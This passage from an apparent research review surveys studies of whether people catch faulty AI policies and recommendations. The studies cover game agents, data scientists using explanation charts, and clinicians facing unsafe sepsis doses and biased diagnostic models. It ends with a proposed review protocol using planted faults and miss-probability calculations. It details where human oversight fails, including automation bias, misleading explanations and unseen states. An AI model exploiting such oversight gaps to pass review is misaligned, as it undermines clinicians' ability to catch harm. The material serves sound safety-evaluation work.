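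| What the researchers changed | Correct with generated pictures | Correct without |
|---|---|---|
| Moved an essential object | 86% | 33% |
| Removed an essential object | 84% | 42% |
| Blocked an essential object | 62% | 27% |
| Removed a non-essential object | 27% | 3% |
| All four | 64.9% | 26.5% |

After correcting for luck, about 63% knew the cause with the pictures and 22% without. The pictures did not make the task take longer.

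The hardest case is the one most like a policy that follows a misleading cue. The agent had come to depend on the missing object, although the recipe didn't require it. Without the pictures, 1 of 33 people identified the object, when about two would have done so by guessing. With the pictures, 27 of 37 still missed it. People probably look first among the things the task requires, so they are least likely to suspect an irrelevant object.

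The task was easier than a review in one important way, because the researchers always included a snapshot of the moment when the agent went wrong, which a reviewer would have to find. People who saw the pictures also reported more trust in the system, which Singh and colleagues count as a benefit. If participants meant that they trusted the agent rather than the explanations, the result is worrying, since they had just watched four failures.

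### Noticing overridden decisions

*Decisions that Explain Themselves* (Wu, Yan and colleagues, 2022) reports the highest hit rate, from a test with seven developers of reinforcement-learning systems. The researchers replaced ten of the agents' decisions in a driving simulator and asked the developers to report abnormal behaviour. Their tool, LangXRL, hides one object at a time from the agent and measures how much the agent's choice changes. It then writes a sentence about the object with the most influence, for example that the car braked because a pedestrian was crossing. Users can also edit what the agent saw and watch its action change.

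The developers caught 61 of the 70 replaced decisions, or 87.1%. With a rival method that learns from explanations written by human observers, the figure was 66.2%. No whole number out of 70 gives that percentage, so it is unclear how the researchers calculated it.

The developers also reported 33 decisions that nobody had replaced, and other practitioners agreed that 27 of these were abnormal. The researchers report the remaining six as an error rate of 18.2% (six of 33). Those six are 6.4% of all 94 reports. Neither figure is a false-alarm rate, which depends on how many sound decisions the developers looked at and accepted.

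A replaced decision is relatively easy to notice because it breaks the agent's own pattern, as when a car that normally brakes for pedestrians suddenly fails to. A proxy-driven policy makes the same mistake every time, so the mistake looks like normal behaviour. The comparison between the two methods is also uneven, since the rival method's explanations were plain text without an interactive tool. All the developers had explanations, so the study cannot show how many of the 61 they would have caught by just watching the cars.

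Wu and colleagues also checked whether the reports were useful by correcting the reported decisions, which raised the agents' success rate from 20.6% to 62.3%. *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs* (2026) uses repair as its main measure. This measure doesn't rely on people's opinions of an explanation, but an explanation can help repair a known bug without helping anyone discover it.

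### Transparent models and large mistakes

Researchers have studied error detection for longer in prediction models, which estimate or classify something, than in policies, which choose a series of actions. The results offer little evidence that people who can see how a model works will notice when it is wrong.

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 members of the public estimated New York apartment prices with a model's help. Some participants saw the model's formula, while others saw only its predictions, which were the same for both groups. The formula added $350,000 for each bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so its price for a one-bedroom, three-bathroom apartment was far too high.

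People who saw a formula with only two variables were best at predicting the model's output. But people who saw a formula stayed closer to the absurd price than those who saw no formula (p = 0.003). A second experiment, with prices scaled down to typical American levels, gave the same result.

The researchers suspected that the numbers in the formula distracted people from the unusual apartment. In the third experiment, participants estimated every price before they saw the model, and the disadvantage disappeared. In the fourth, a warning that the apartment was unusual improved everyone's estimates and again left no clear difference between the groups.

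Transparency did help the people who designed the experiment. They read the formula, saw that it overvalued bathrooms, and invented an apartment to expose the error. They were examining the whole model for weaknesses, much as a reviewer would before a policy is used, whereas participants were judging one apartment at a time, much as a user would when deciding whether to reject a model's output. The experiments therefore count more against showing a formula at the moment of decision than against reading a policy in advance.

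### Cues that nobody suspected

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether explanations reveal a misleading cue to people who are not looking for it. They planted cues in training images, such as a hospital tag on the X-rays of one age group. They counted a model as faulty if adding the cue switched its answer to the class associated with the cue more than 85% of the time, and as sound if this happened less than 10% of the time.

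Two hundred people, about half of whom had trained a model before, then rated from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely) whether they would recommend using a dog-breed classifier. The researchers warned only one of the two groups that the model might rely on misleading cues. The table shows the median ratings.

| What participants saw | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning |
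|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Saliency maps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, explanations lowered people's rating of the faulty model from 4 to 3, but people did not reject it. The influential training images also made people less sure of the sound model, so they did not help people tell the two models apart. The only rating below neutral came from people who had both a warning and concept scores, which measure how much a model relies on a named feature. Someone has to name the feature before the program can score it, so this method works only for cues that someone already suspects.

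Saliency maps also produced false alarms. Adebayo and colleagues compared maps for tagged hand X-rays with an ideal map that marked only the tag. On a scale where 1 means identical, the faulty model's maps scored 0.65 to 0.81 and the sound model's maps scored 0.46 to 0.61. A tag that stands out in the image may therefore stand out in the map even when the model does not use it.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a way to compare how well different kinds of explanation expose a cue that is unknown in advance, and concludes more optimistically that some may be effective. This could help a team choose a method, but a measurable difference between explanations helps a reviewer only if they notice it.

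### Data scientists who trusted the charts

Professional data scientists also miss problems. Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, gave 11 of them a model that predicts income, charts explaining it, and questions designed to bring out six common problems. On average, the participants noticed about 2.5 of the six, even though any expression of confusion or suspicion counted as noticing a problem. They still rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

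One planted fault set the age of a tenth of the high earners to 38, which produced a sharp peak in the chart at that age. Four of the 11 participants noticed the fault. Another saw the peak but accepted it, saying, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense."

Whether people found a problem depended heavily on how directly the question pointed to it. When asked directly whether a model trained on 1994 data might not work today, ten people recognized the problem. Only one noticed that the data listed the same type of employer under three names, because that question just asked how employment and income were related.

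In a survey of 197 practitioners, researchers swapped the labels on some of the charts so that the least important variables appeared most important. People who saw these charts were less confident in the model but no less willing to deploy it, and they rarely voiced suspicion. Those with more experience of machine learning were somewhat less willing to deploy it.

Kaur, Conrad and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Gone Bad*, later added the missing comparison with people who had no such tools. They asked 119 practitioners five multiple-choice questions about a similar model. Those without built-in explanations averaged 59% correct and took about 20 minutes. Those with one of four explanation tools averaged 41% to 44% and took three to five minutes. Two of the five options counted as correct for each question, so guessing would average 40%, only slightly below the scores of people with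 tools.

The researchers think that people with charts stopped at the plausible answer the charts quickly gave them, while those without charts had to read documentation and write code. People did no better with interactive tools than with fixed charts, and many found the interactive tools tiring to use. Experience made people slightly less likely to choose the wrong answer that the chart made most obvious, but not more thorough. The experiment mostly tested understanding rather than fault-finding, but people who misread a model are unlikely to find its faults.

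### What made faults easier to find

Knowing that a fault exists seems to help people find it. The Space Invaders study, the coffee study and the test with replaced decisions had the best results, and participants in all three knew there was something to find. Only Adebayo and colleagues varied this knowledge within one experiment. Their results suggest that a warning alone is not enough, since people who had a warning but no explanation still gave the faulty model a 4.

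A list of candidates also helps, because people can compare the options instead of searching from scratch, and they see possibilities they would not have considered. The coffee and Space Invaders studies both supplied a list, and the data scientists did best when the problem was named in the question. The students who used ASQ-IT had no list, and half failed to name the exact trigger.

The evidence on showing people an action's consequences is more mixed. In the Ms. Pac-Man study, the two explanations that covered future events did better than the two that covered a single action. But one of the better two was a video and the other was a forecast with a minus sign that pointed to the fault, so the format may have mattered as much as the content. Seeing a bad outcome also does not reveal its cause. In the coffee study, everyone watched the agent fail, yet about three-quarters of the answers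 given without the pictures were wrong.

Reviewers of a medical policy usually have none of these advantages, but they can list the faults they suspect and test for each one.

### From game players to experts

The crowd workers in the Ms. Pac-Man study earned £5 for about 15 minutes' work. A clinician reviewing a sepsis policy has more at stake, more time and, above all, relevant knowledge. Eating dots is not wrong in itself, so the crowd workers had to infer a goal from behaviour that could fit several. A clinician who sees a policy leave shock untreated can object to the action without working out what the policy is optimizing. These studies may therefore underestimate how well experts can spot gross errors.

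Expertise may help less with subtle faults. The data scientists were experts in models but still accepted strange charts and stopped at the first plausible answer. A clinician who can think of a reason for almost any dose might do the same. Mistakes are also easier to see in games, because a player can lose a life within seconds of a bad move. A patient with sepsis may die days later despite good treatment or recover despite bad treatment.

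The percentages are therefore more useful for comparing ways of presenting a policy than for predicting how many faults a panel of clinicians would find. To measure that, a study would have to give experts whole policies from their own field, some sound and some with planted faults, without telling them which had faults or what kinds to expect, and none of these studies did.

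## How often clinicians reject unsafe recommendations

Studies with clinicians come closer to a real review because they judge advice in their own field. The most realistic is the simulation in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, run by a team that included several of the AI Clinician's developers. Each doctor judged one recommendation at a time and never saw a whole policy.

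### Six patients in a simulated ward

Thirty-eight intensive-care doctors each saw six simulated patients with sepsis in a room set up like an intensive-care unit. The patient was a mannequin that they could examine, with a working monitor, a paper chart and a handover note. One of the researchers played the nurse. The researchers wrote all the recommendations themselves but told the doctors they came from an AI system, which had supposedly done well on old records but had not yet been tested on new patients.

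With each patient, the doctor went through these steps:

1. Assess the patient, choose doses of fluid and vasopressor for the next hour, and say whether a senior colleague's opinion would be welcome. (Senior doctors could ask for a second opinion.)
2. Look at the AI's recommended doses and say how far they agreed with them.
3. Choose the doses again, and again say whether they wanted help.
4. Say whether they would stop the recommendation if a machine were about to carry it out.

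The last question separates unsafe recommendations from those a doctor simply disagrees with, since a doctor may prefer a different dose without thinking the recommended one would endanger the patient.

Each doctor received four safe recommendations and two unsafe ones, for a total of 152 safe and 76 unsafe. The unsafe ones were extreme overdoses or underdoses. For example, one sharply increased the vasopressor dose for a patient with infected, leaking heart valves and already high blood pressure. The first recommendation was always safe so that the doctors would begin with some trust in the system.

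The doctors stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations (95% confidence interval 75% to 91%) and 29% of the safe ones (21% to 37%). The study's abstract gives 92% for unsafe recommendations because it also counts cases where doctors didn't stop the recommendation but asked for a senior opinion. We can reasonably assume that a senior colleague would usually have stopped it. But the abstract compares this 92% with the 29%, which excludes requests for help. Doctors asked for help after 36% of the safe recommendations, so a false-alarm rate that included these requests would be between 36% and 65%.

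Junior doctors, those with less than five years in intensive care, asked for a second opinion more often than senior doctors (70% versus 28%). They stopped slightly fewer unsafe recommendations, but the difference could easily be due to chance. A hospital that lets junior doctors use such a system therefore depends on a senior colleague being available.

The nurse also made up to three scripted attempts to change each doctor's decision on one of the two unsafe recommendations. Two of the 38 doctors, both junior, switched from stopping the recommendation to letting it through. A colleague can therefore persuade a doctor to reverse a correct rejection, but two cases are too few to estimate how often this would happen on a ward, where the pressure might come from someone more senior.

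Doctors can reject an unsafe dose recommendation and still move their own dose closer to it. On average, doctors changed their vasopressor dose by 0.08 micrograms per kilogram per minute after an unsafe recommendation, compared with 0.01 after a safe one. Some of the change after unsafe recommendations came from doctors who accepted the advice, and those who changed their dose the most tended to ask for help.

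Clinicians in the study probably rejected unsafe recommendations more often than they would in practice. The researchers chose extreme doses so that most clinicians would agree they were inappropriate, and they acknowledge that this may inflate the rate. A third of the recommendations were unsafe, which would be alarming in a real system, and the doctors had no time limit and no other patients waiting.

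### When most recommendations are safe

A hospital that investigates every stopped recommendation will want to know how many of them were really unsafe. This depends on how common unsafe recommendations are:

share of stops that are justified = (b × h) ÷ (b × h + (1 − b) × f)

Here b is the share of recommendations that are unsafe (the base rate), h is the hit rate and f is the false-alarm rate. The table applies the simulation's rates, h = 83% and f = 29%, to 10,000 recommendations.

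| Unsafe recommendations | Unsafe and stopped | Unsafe and missed | Safe but stopped | Share of stops that are justified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 3 (as in the simulation) | 2,767 | 567 | 1,933 | 59% |
| 1 in 20 | 415 | 85 | 2,755 | 13% |
| 1 in 100 | 83 | 17 | 2,871 | 3% |

Real systems are probably nearer the lower rows. Experts' hazard rules flagged about 2% of the AI Clinician's decisions, and if that share of doses were unsafe, about 6% of stops would be justified. In *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, cardiologists found clinically significant false statements in 6.5% of a language model's responses. False statements are a different kind of error from unsafe doses, but if 6.5% of doses were unsafe, about 17% of stops would be justified.

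The doctors' check is still useful. If 1 in 20 recommendations is unsafe, only about 1 in 80 of those the doctors accept will be. But they also reject 29% of the acceptable recommendations, 2,755 in all. For half of their rejections to be justified at this base rate, they would have to reject only about 4% of acceptable recommendations while still rejecting as many unsafe ones.

The two rates would probably change in practice too. A doctor who has seen hundreds of sensible recommendations may stop looking closely, which would lower both. The calculation is therefore a better guide to the scale of the problem than to what a particular hospital would see.

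### Whether stopping a safe dose is an error

These stops may not all be false alarms, because good doctors differ widely in how they treat sepsis. Before they saw any advice, the doctors in the simulation prescribed very different doses for the same patient. In the half of the group whose eye movements the researchers could track, a doctor's fluid dose differed from the group's average by a mean of 217 ml an hour. A dose that one panel of experts considers safe can therefore be far from what a particular doctor would give.

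The doctors had been briefed that stopping a recommendation meant more than disagreeing with it. If they followed this instruction, they saw danger in 29% of the doses that the researchers considered safe. But some may have stopped a dose only because they would not have chosen it, or because they disliked the idea of a machine giving it automatically.

Needlessly stopping a recommendation does the patient little harm if the doctor's own dose is just as good. But if the policy is meant to improve on standard practice, doctors are most likely to stop the recommendations that could do so.

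Showing the same recommendation to many doctors would help distinguish unsafe doses from those that doctors merely disagree about. If one doctor in ten would stop a dose, that may reflect ordinary differences in practice, but if nine in ten would, there is probably something wrong with it. The published rates combine all the safe doses, so they do not show whether doctors objected often to a few of them or occasionally to many.

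### Where the doctors looked

Each recommendation came with four explanations on the same screen. They showed how much higher the recommended action's Q-value was than those of the alternatives, how the doses would change the predicted short-term risk of death, which five measurements mattered most, and which three earlier patients had most influenced the advice. If explanations help doctors catch bad advice, we might expect doctors to study them when a recommendation looks wrong.

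Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024), in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, used glasses that track eye movements to record where doctors looked when an AI gave safe and unsafe recommendations. The glasses worked for 19 of the 38 doctors. Those doctors' eyes rested on the AI screen an average of 962 times when the recommendation was unsafe and 704 times when it was safe (p = 0.002). They looked at the explanations an average of 94 times when the recommendation was unsafe and 75 times when it was safe, a difference that was not statistically significant. They also did not look back at the chart or the monitor more often after an unsafe recommendation.

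The researchers conclude that the explanations did not clearly stop anyone from following bad advice. The data support this but do not show that doctors ignored the explanations. Doctors looked at the explanations about 25% more often, not far below the 37% increase for the whole screen. The researchers acknowledge that 19 doctors were too few to detect a difference of this size.

The explanations were identical for the safe and unsafe versions of each case, so they could not have done much to help doctors tell safe doses from dangerous ones. The doctors probably recognized the unsafe doses from the numbers alone, which is a reasonable way to catch an extreme dose.

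The doctors rated the explanations 3.2 out of 4 for usefulness on average, but a doctor's rating of each type of explanation had no relation to how often the doctor looked at it.

### Wrong advice that looks ordinary

Clinicians do much worse when the advice is wrong but not extreme. Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues asked 220 clinicians, most of them psychiatrists, to choose antidepressants for invented patients (*How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, 2021). Five experts had rated each drug for each patient as a poor choice (0), a fair one (0.5) or the best one (1). A third of the recommendations were poor choices, such as venlafaxine for a patient with heart disease caused by high blood pressure.

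Without advice, the clinicians scored an average of 0.357. Correct advice made no significant difference (0.384), but wrong advice lowered the score to 0.299. Scores were lowest (0.262) when wrong advice came with four facts from the patient's history, presented as the reasons for it. Only with this type of explanation did wrong advice bring scores clearly below the unaided level, though the differences between explanations were small. True facts about the patient may make a bad recommendation seem well reasoned.

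The same experiment shows why a high rejection rate is not enough. Clinicians who said they were extremely familiar with machine learning chose the recommended drug only 5% of the time, compared with 34% for those who were not familiar with it at all. But clinicians who were more familiar with it also tended to score lower. They rejected good advice along with bad, and were no better at telling them apart.

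Clinicians can become less likely to reject a wrong recommendation after several correct ones have built up their trust. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the share fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

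Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, found a smaller effect among 259 hospital clinicians. The clinicians chose treatments for patients with acute respiratory failure, who cannot get enough oxygen or clear enough carbon dioxide. The causes could be pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease or a combination of these. When the AI's prediction was wrong, clinicians chose the right treatment 50% of the time if they saw it and 62% if they worked without AI. Seeing the wrong predictions therefore reduced the number of right decisions by about a fifth.

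The study also tested whether it would help to hide the wrong predictions and tell clinicians that the model was leaving the decision to them. This restored part of the lost accuracy, but clinicians then left more conditions untreated than they did without AI. Clinicians had confirmed beforehand that the message did not indicate whether the patient had the condition, but some may still have read it as a sign that nothing was wrong. Withholding doubtful advice can therefore still influence the decision.

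### Correcting advice instead of rejecting it

A doctor can also respond to poor advice by changing part of it. Sivaraman and colleagues tested this in an experiment with 228 critical-care physicians in the United States. They used six difficult sepsis cases, chosen partly because their system performs poorly on complicated patients. For each case, five experts who had not seen the system's advice rated 14 to 16 possible treatments, and the researchers counted the highest-rated ones as optimal. One group of physicians saw a single recommended treatment, another saw two or three options to consider, and the third saw one to three options to avoid. Each physician also decided one case without advice.

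| Advice | Optimal choices | Optimal choices if physicians had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | – |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| Options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Physicians who saw a single recommendation did far better than the recommendation itself. They chose exactly the recommended treatment in 26.8% of cases, compared with 8.0% for physicians without advice, and the increase was not clearly smaller when the recommendation was poor, so they were not simply detecting and discarding poor advice. In many cases, they improved on the recommendation by changing only part of it, such as accepting the advice on fluid but changing the vasopressor. When the advice was poor, choices one step away from it were optimal much more often than choices further away, so the best treatment was often close to the recommended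 one.

Physicians were also poor at resisting false warnings. When the system wrongly told them to avoid good treatments, they chose those treatments 4.1% of the time, compared with 15.5% without the warning. False warnings in a safety display can therefore mislead doctors, as bad recommendations can.

None of the three kinds of advice produced significantly better decisions than no advice, so the 56.3% may partly be luck. The experiment still shows that counting only accepted and rejected recommendations leaves out much of what doctors do. Errors are also hard to define in these cases. Without advice, physicians chose an average of 7.7 different treatments per case, and more than half of their choices were not among the experts' top-rated treatments.

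### When the wrong reason is in plain view

In all these experiments, clinicians could reject bad advice only by recognizing that the answer was bad. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* comes closer to testing whether they recognize bad reasoning behind the advice. In that study, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) asked 457 hospital clinicians to judge whether patients with acute respiratory failure had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Each clinician diagnosed two patients without AI, three with predictions from an ordinary model and three with predictions from a deliberately biased one.

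The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one of the biased models, which gave patients aged 80 or over a high probability of pneumonia. Half of the clinicians also saw saliency maps of the chest X-rays, shown as coloured heatmaps. For this model, the heatmap highlighted low bone density, a sign of age, instead of the lungs, so these clinicians could see the proxy behind the prediction.

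| AI predictions | Change in accuracy without heatmaps | Change in accuracy with heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 percentage points | +4.4 percentage points |
| Biased model | −11.3 percentage points | −9.1 percentage points |

The changes are relative to an accuracy of 73.0% without AI. With the biased model, heatmaps improved accuracy by 2.3 points, but the confidence interval runs from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2. The heatmaps may have helped a little, but they did not make up for the accuracy lost to the biased model. According to an article in The Hospitalist, a publication for hospital doctors, the clinicians' most common error was diagnosing conditions that the patient did not have. Jabbour told the reporter that the team had meant the faulty heatmaps to be obvious and had expected clinicians to notice them.

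The result suggests that showing clinicians a model's reasons may not be enough to keep its wrong predictions from influencing them. However, the clinicians' task was to diagnose the patient, not to assess the model, and the researchers measured only whether the diagnosis was right. Some clinicians may have noticed the odd heatmap and still let the prediction influence them, while others may not have known how to read it. A reviewer assigned to look for wrong reasons, who sees the same bones highlighted in patient after patient, might well do better.

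A recommendation can be more dangerous with a convincing reason than with none. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians in dermatology used a language model that answers medical questions and cites sources. They first answered each question alone, then read the model's answer and sources, judged whether the sources supported the answer, and could change their own. Overall, their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

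In 48 decisions, the physician was right at first and the model was wrong. Physicians kept their correct answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought no source supported the model's answer (92%), but in only 8 of the 23 cases where they thought at least one did (35%). These numbers are small, and the physicians judged the sources themselves, so someone already inclined to change their mind may have been more willing to see support. But the difference is large and fits the result for antidepressants, where wrong advice did the most harm when it came with specific facts about the patient.

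### Doctors and the AI Clinician's own advice

Two studies used recommendations from the AI Clinician or a close copy of it. Neither study planted faults in the recommendations, so they cannot measure how often doctors catch faults, but they show how doctors respond to a real learned policy.

In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023), 86 intensive-care doctors chose hourly doses for patients from the hospital records. For each patient, they saw either the record alone or the record with the doses other doctors had given in similar cases, the AI Clinician's recommendation, or the recommendation and an explanation. The recommendation shifted fluid doses by an average of 90 ml an hour from those chosen with the record alone, or 85 ml an hour when it came with an explanation. The shift in vasopressor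 dose was the same with and without the explanation.

The explanation listed the five measurements on which the patient most resembled the average patient in the same state, so it showed why the AI Clinician had assigned the patient to that state but not why it recommended one dose over another. Several doctors commented that the listed variables did not seem physiologically plausible. Their suspicion about the policy was reasonable, but the list did not give them the information they needed to investigate it.

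In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, 24 intensive-care clinicians thought aloud while treating four patients. The researchers chose moments when the recommendation from a replica of the AI Clinician differed substantially from what most doctors had done. Clinicians who saw the recommendation made the same overall choice as the AI in about 42% of decisions, compared with 33% for those who did not see it. Most of the agreement therefore had little to do with the advice.

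In the recordings, clinicians responded to the system in four ways. Seven ignored it throughout. Twelve negotiated, for example by accepting the fluid but not the vasopressor, or by giving the fluid first and waiting to see whether the vasopressor was needed. Three either followed the whole recommendation or overruled it, depending on how sure they were. Two always accepted at least part of it.

The clinicians' remarks show that experts can question a policy's reasons without prompting. One objected to starting vasopressors in a patient without low blood pressure, the same type of recommendation that Jeter and colleagues criticized. Another expected the advice to depend on the pressure in the large veins near the heart, and was puzzled to see a measure of kidney function in the explanation instead. Several noticed that the fluid doses were too small to be useful, and one compared 75 ml over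 four hours to "sprinkling water on her." The small doses reflect a fault in the AI Clinician's design, because its dose bands divide the recorded doses into groups with similar counts, and most recorded doses were small.

One clinician accepted a recommendation because its score was higher and took this to mean that patients who received it had done better. The score was a Q-value, which is the estimate a reviewer should question. Explanations made clinicians feel more confident and rate the system as more useful, but did not noticeably change how often they followed its recommendations.

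### An extreme dose and a bad reason

At one end of the results, doctors stopped 83% of extreme doses. At the other, inexperienced radiologists gave the right rating only 20% of the time after a wrong suggestion. These figures are not directly comparable, because the first counts rejected recommendations and the second counts correct answers. But one would expect this contrast if people mainly catch advice far outside the normal range. An extreme dose looks wrong to anyone who knows the usual doses, whatever policy produced it.

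A policy can choose an ordinary dose for a bad reason. For the patient recovering from heart surgery, the policy recommended about 212 ml of fluid an hour. In the simulation, a doctor's dose differed from the group's by about that much on average, so a doctor who saw only the number might have taken it for a colleague's preference. Only the patient's notes and the small number of cases behind the recommendation revealed the fault.

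Other faults, such as giving less treatment as lactate rises, appear only when several recommendations are compared. The 83% hit rate is therefore a poor guide to how many of these faults a panel would find. The panel's rate could be much lower because the individual doses look normal, or higher because the panel can use tools that a bedside doctor does not have.

Testing this would require keeping the recommended dose the same and corrupting only the explanation. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* describes such an experiment. For ten cases, the researchers shuffled the measurements in an explanation and the contributions attributed to them, and experts checked that the result did not resemble any plausible but rare case. Doctors then saw the system's usual insulin dose beside the false explanation, without any warning.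 The researchers measured the effect on the doctors' doses and confidence, but not how many doctors noticed the fault. A larger version that also asked doctors whether the reasoning was sound would measure how often they notice such faults, which policy reviewers need to know.

### Pilots, grid operators and engineers

These rejection rates all come from clinicians, but *Augmentation or erosion* traces the idea of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice and disregard contrary evidence, to aviation research that predates medical AI. Jacobs and colleagues also cite work on cockpit design as evidence that the way a system presents information affects how well people use it. So there is no reason to think that pilots, grid operators or process engineers are immune to these problems.

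Grid operators' hit rates could still be very different from those of doctors. An operator can often simulate a proposed switching action before carrying it out, to see whether a line would overload. A doctor has no equally reliable way to test a dose in advance. But an operator may have only minutes to respond to a fault, while the doctors in the simulation could take as long as they liked. A utility that wants to rely on its operators to catch bad recommendations should measure their hit and false-alarm rates on its own system by planting bad recommendations, including some that look ordinary and some that are extreme.

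## Running a review and deciding what its result shows

A team can measure how well its reviewers detect faults by mixing planted faults in with the policy's real decisions during the review. Other precautions keep reviewers from simply agreeing with the policy or with one another. The following procedure is a proposal that draws on the studies with game players, data scientists and clinicians, none of which tested a complete review of this kind.

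### The order of a review

Suppose a hospital asks five intensive-care doctors to review a sepsis policy before anyone uses it. They could proceed in this order:

1. Write down what the policy should do and what it must never do. The doctors list the situations they consider dangerous, the treatment they expect in each, and any forbidden actions. They do this before seeing the policy because people can often find a reason for an answer already in front of them.
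2. Record the exact version of the policy, and confirm that any tree or summary comes from that version.
3. Have each doctor commit to a treatment before seeing the policy's. The doctor reads the patient's record and enters a dose, with a range of other doses that would be acceptable. In the apartment-price experiments, estimating first removed the disadvantage of seeing the formula. The range helps to separate a dangerous dose from one the doctor merely would not have chosen.
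4. Keep the doctors apart until all of them have recorded their judgements. If they talk first, the most senior may settle the matter, and the hospital gets one opinion instead of five. They should still confer afterwards, since one of them may have noticed something in the notes that the others missed. The hospital should keep both the original and the revised judgements.
5. Include planted faults and sound items among the policy's real decisions, to measure the hit rate and the false-alarm rate.
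6. Record what nobody saw. If none of the patients shown had kidney failure, the review provides no evidence about patients with kidney failure, and the people who later decide on the policy need to know that.
7. Test every suspicion on the records or in simulation. The doctors should write down beforehand which result would confirm it, or they may explain away an awkward one. Where no test can settle the matter, the hospital has to decide whether to block the action in the meantime.
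8. After a repair, review the policy again with new cases. A retrained policy can differ from the old one in states that had nothing to do with the repair.

### Planting faults

The easiest way to plant a fault is to replace the policy's action in one state, for example by multiplying a vasopressor dose by ten. Most doctors would catch that, but catching it would not show whether they can find a fault that the policy repeats. To test that, developers can train a second policy with a known defect, such as a reward based only on blood pressure or a state description without lactate, and mix some of its decisions into the review. They have to confirm that the defect changed those decisions, because a faulty policy still chooses sensible actions in many states.

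The hospital should report a separate hit rate for each kind of fault, because a doctor may be good at spotting one kind and poor at spotting another. The kinds are extreme doses, ordinary doses based on data from only a few patients, and patterns that appear only across several states. The review has to present a pattern fault as a group of states.

Sound items should be chosen as carefully as faulty ones. Experts outside the panel should agree in advance that each sound item is acceptable, and some should be unusual treatments supported by good evidence. Otherwise a doctor could score well by rejecting everything unfamiliar.

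The doctors can know that the review contains planted faults, as long as they do not know how many or where. Knowing this may make them more alert than they would be at the bedside, but that is an advantage in a review, and they will be equally alert when they look at the real decisions. The developers should reveal which items they planted only after the doctors have recorded all their objections. Afterwards, they must delete the faulty copy of the policy so that nobody installs it by mistake.

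A small number of planted faults gives only a rough estimate of the hit rate. If a doctor catches 17 out of 20, the rate is 85%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 62% to 97%. A cautious hospital would base its calculations on 62%.

### The chance of missing a fault

Suppose the doctors find nothing wrong. The chance of this happening even though the policy is faulty is

P(no fault found) = (1 − q × h)ⁿ

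where q is the share of faulty states among those shown, h is the hit rate and n is the number of states. If 2% of the states are faulty and a reviewer catches 83% of faults, the rate for extreme doses in the simulated ward, each state has a 1.66% chance of exposing a fault. With 50 states, the chance of finding nothing is 0.9834⁵⁰, or about 43%. Bringing it down to 5% takes about 180 states. At five minutes per state, that is 15 hours of work for each doctor.

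The hit rate for subtler faults is probably lower, which makes the result worse.

| Hit rate | Chance of finding nothing in 50 states | States needed to bring it to 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 36% | about 150 |
| 83% | 43% | about 180 |
| 50% | 61% | about 300 |
| 20% | 82% | about 750 |

Even a perfect reviewer would find nothing in 36% of such reviews, because none of the 50 states would be faulty. Adding reviewers therefore helps little if each already catches most faults. It helps more when faults are subtle, provided the reviewers' mistakes are independent. Five reviewers who each catch 20% of faults would together catch 67%, and the chance of finding nothing in 50 states would fall from 82% to 51%.

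The reviewers' mistakes will not be fully independent, because doctors who trained in the same hospitals share beliefs about good treatment. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the policy's fault is something the whole panel regards as normal practice, such as giving large volumes of fluid. With 180 states, the chance of missing the fault is 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.05, or about 33.5%, and showing more states cannot bring it below 30%. Reviewers from other hospitals and professions would help, as would tests that do not depend on anyone's opinion.

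The rule for selecting states can distort the result even more. In the formula, q is the share of faulty states among those shown, which may be much lower than their share among all states. If a rule based on the policy's Q-values shows faulty states only a tenth as often as they occur, q falls from 2% to 0.2%, and the chance of finding nothing in 180 states rises from 5% to 74%. If the rule never shows them, as with the patient in severe shock whose treatments all had similar Q-values, the review will never find a fault. The calculation is most reliable when the team draws the states at random.

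The states should also come from different patients. If 180 states are 18 successive steps from each of ten patients, and the fault affects 2% of patients, there is an 82% chance that none of the ten is affected.

A review is clean if no objection survives testing. Even a clean review will usually include objections, because at the simulated ward's false-alarm rate of 29%, a doctor who reviews 180 states will reject about 51 sound ones along with three faulty ones. If five doctors review 180 states and object to none, the hospital should ask how closely they looked. The tests matter as much as the doctors. If the tests wrongly clear one real fault in ten, the effective hit rate falls from 83% to 75%.

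The same formula gives the highest fault rate that is still plausible after a review finds no faults. With an 83% hit rate and 95% confidence, finding no faults in 50 states rules out fault rates above about 7%, and finding none in 180 rules out rates above about 2%. In a hospital that makes 10,000 such decisions a year, a 2% fault rate would still mean 200 faulty recommendations.

### How reviews go wrong

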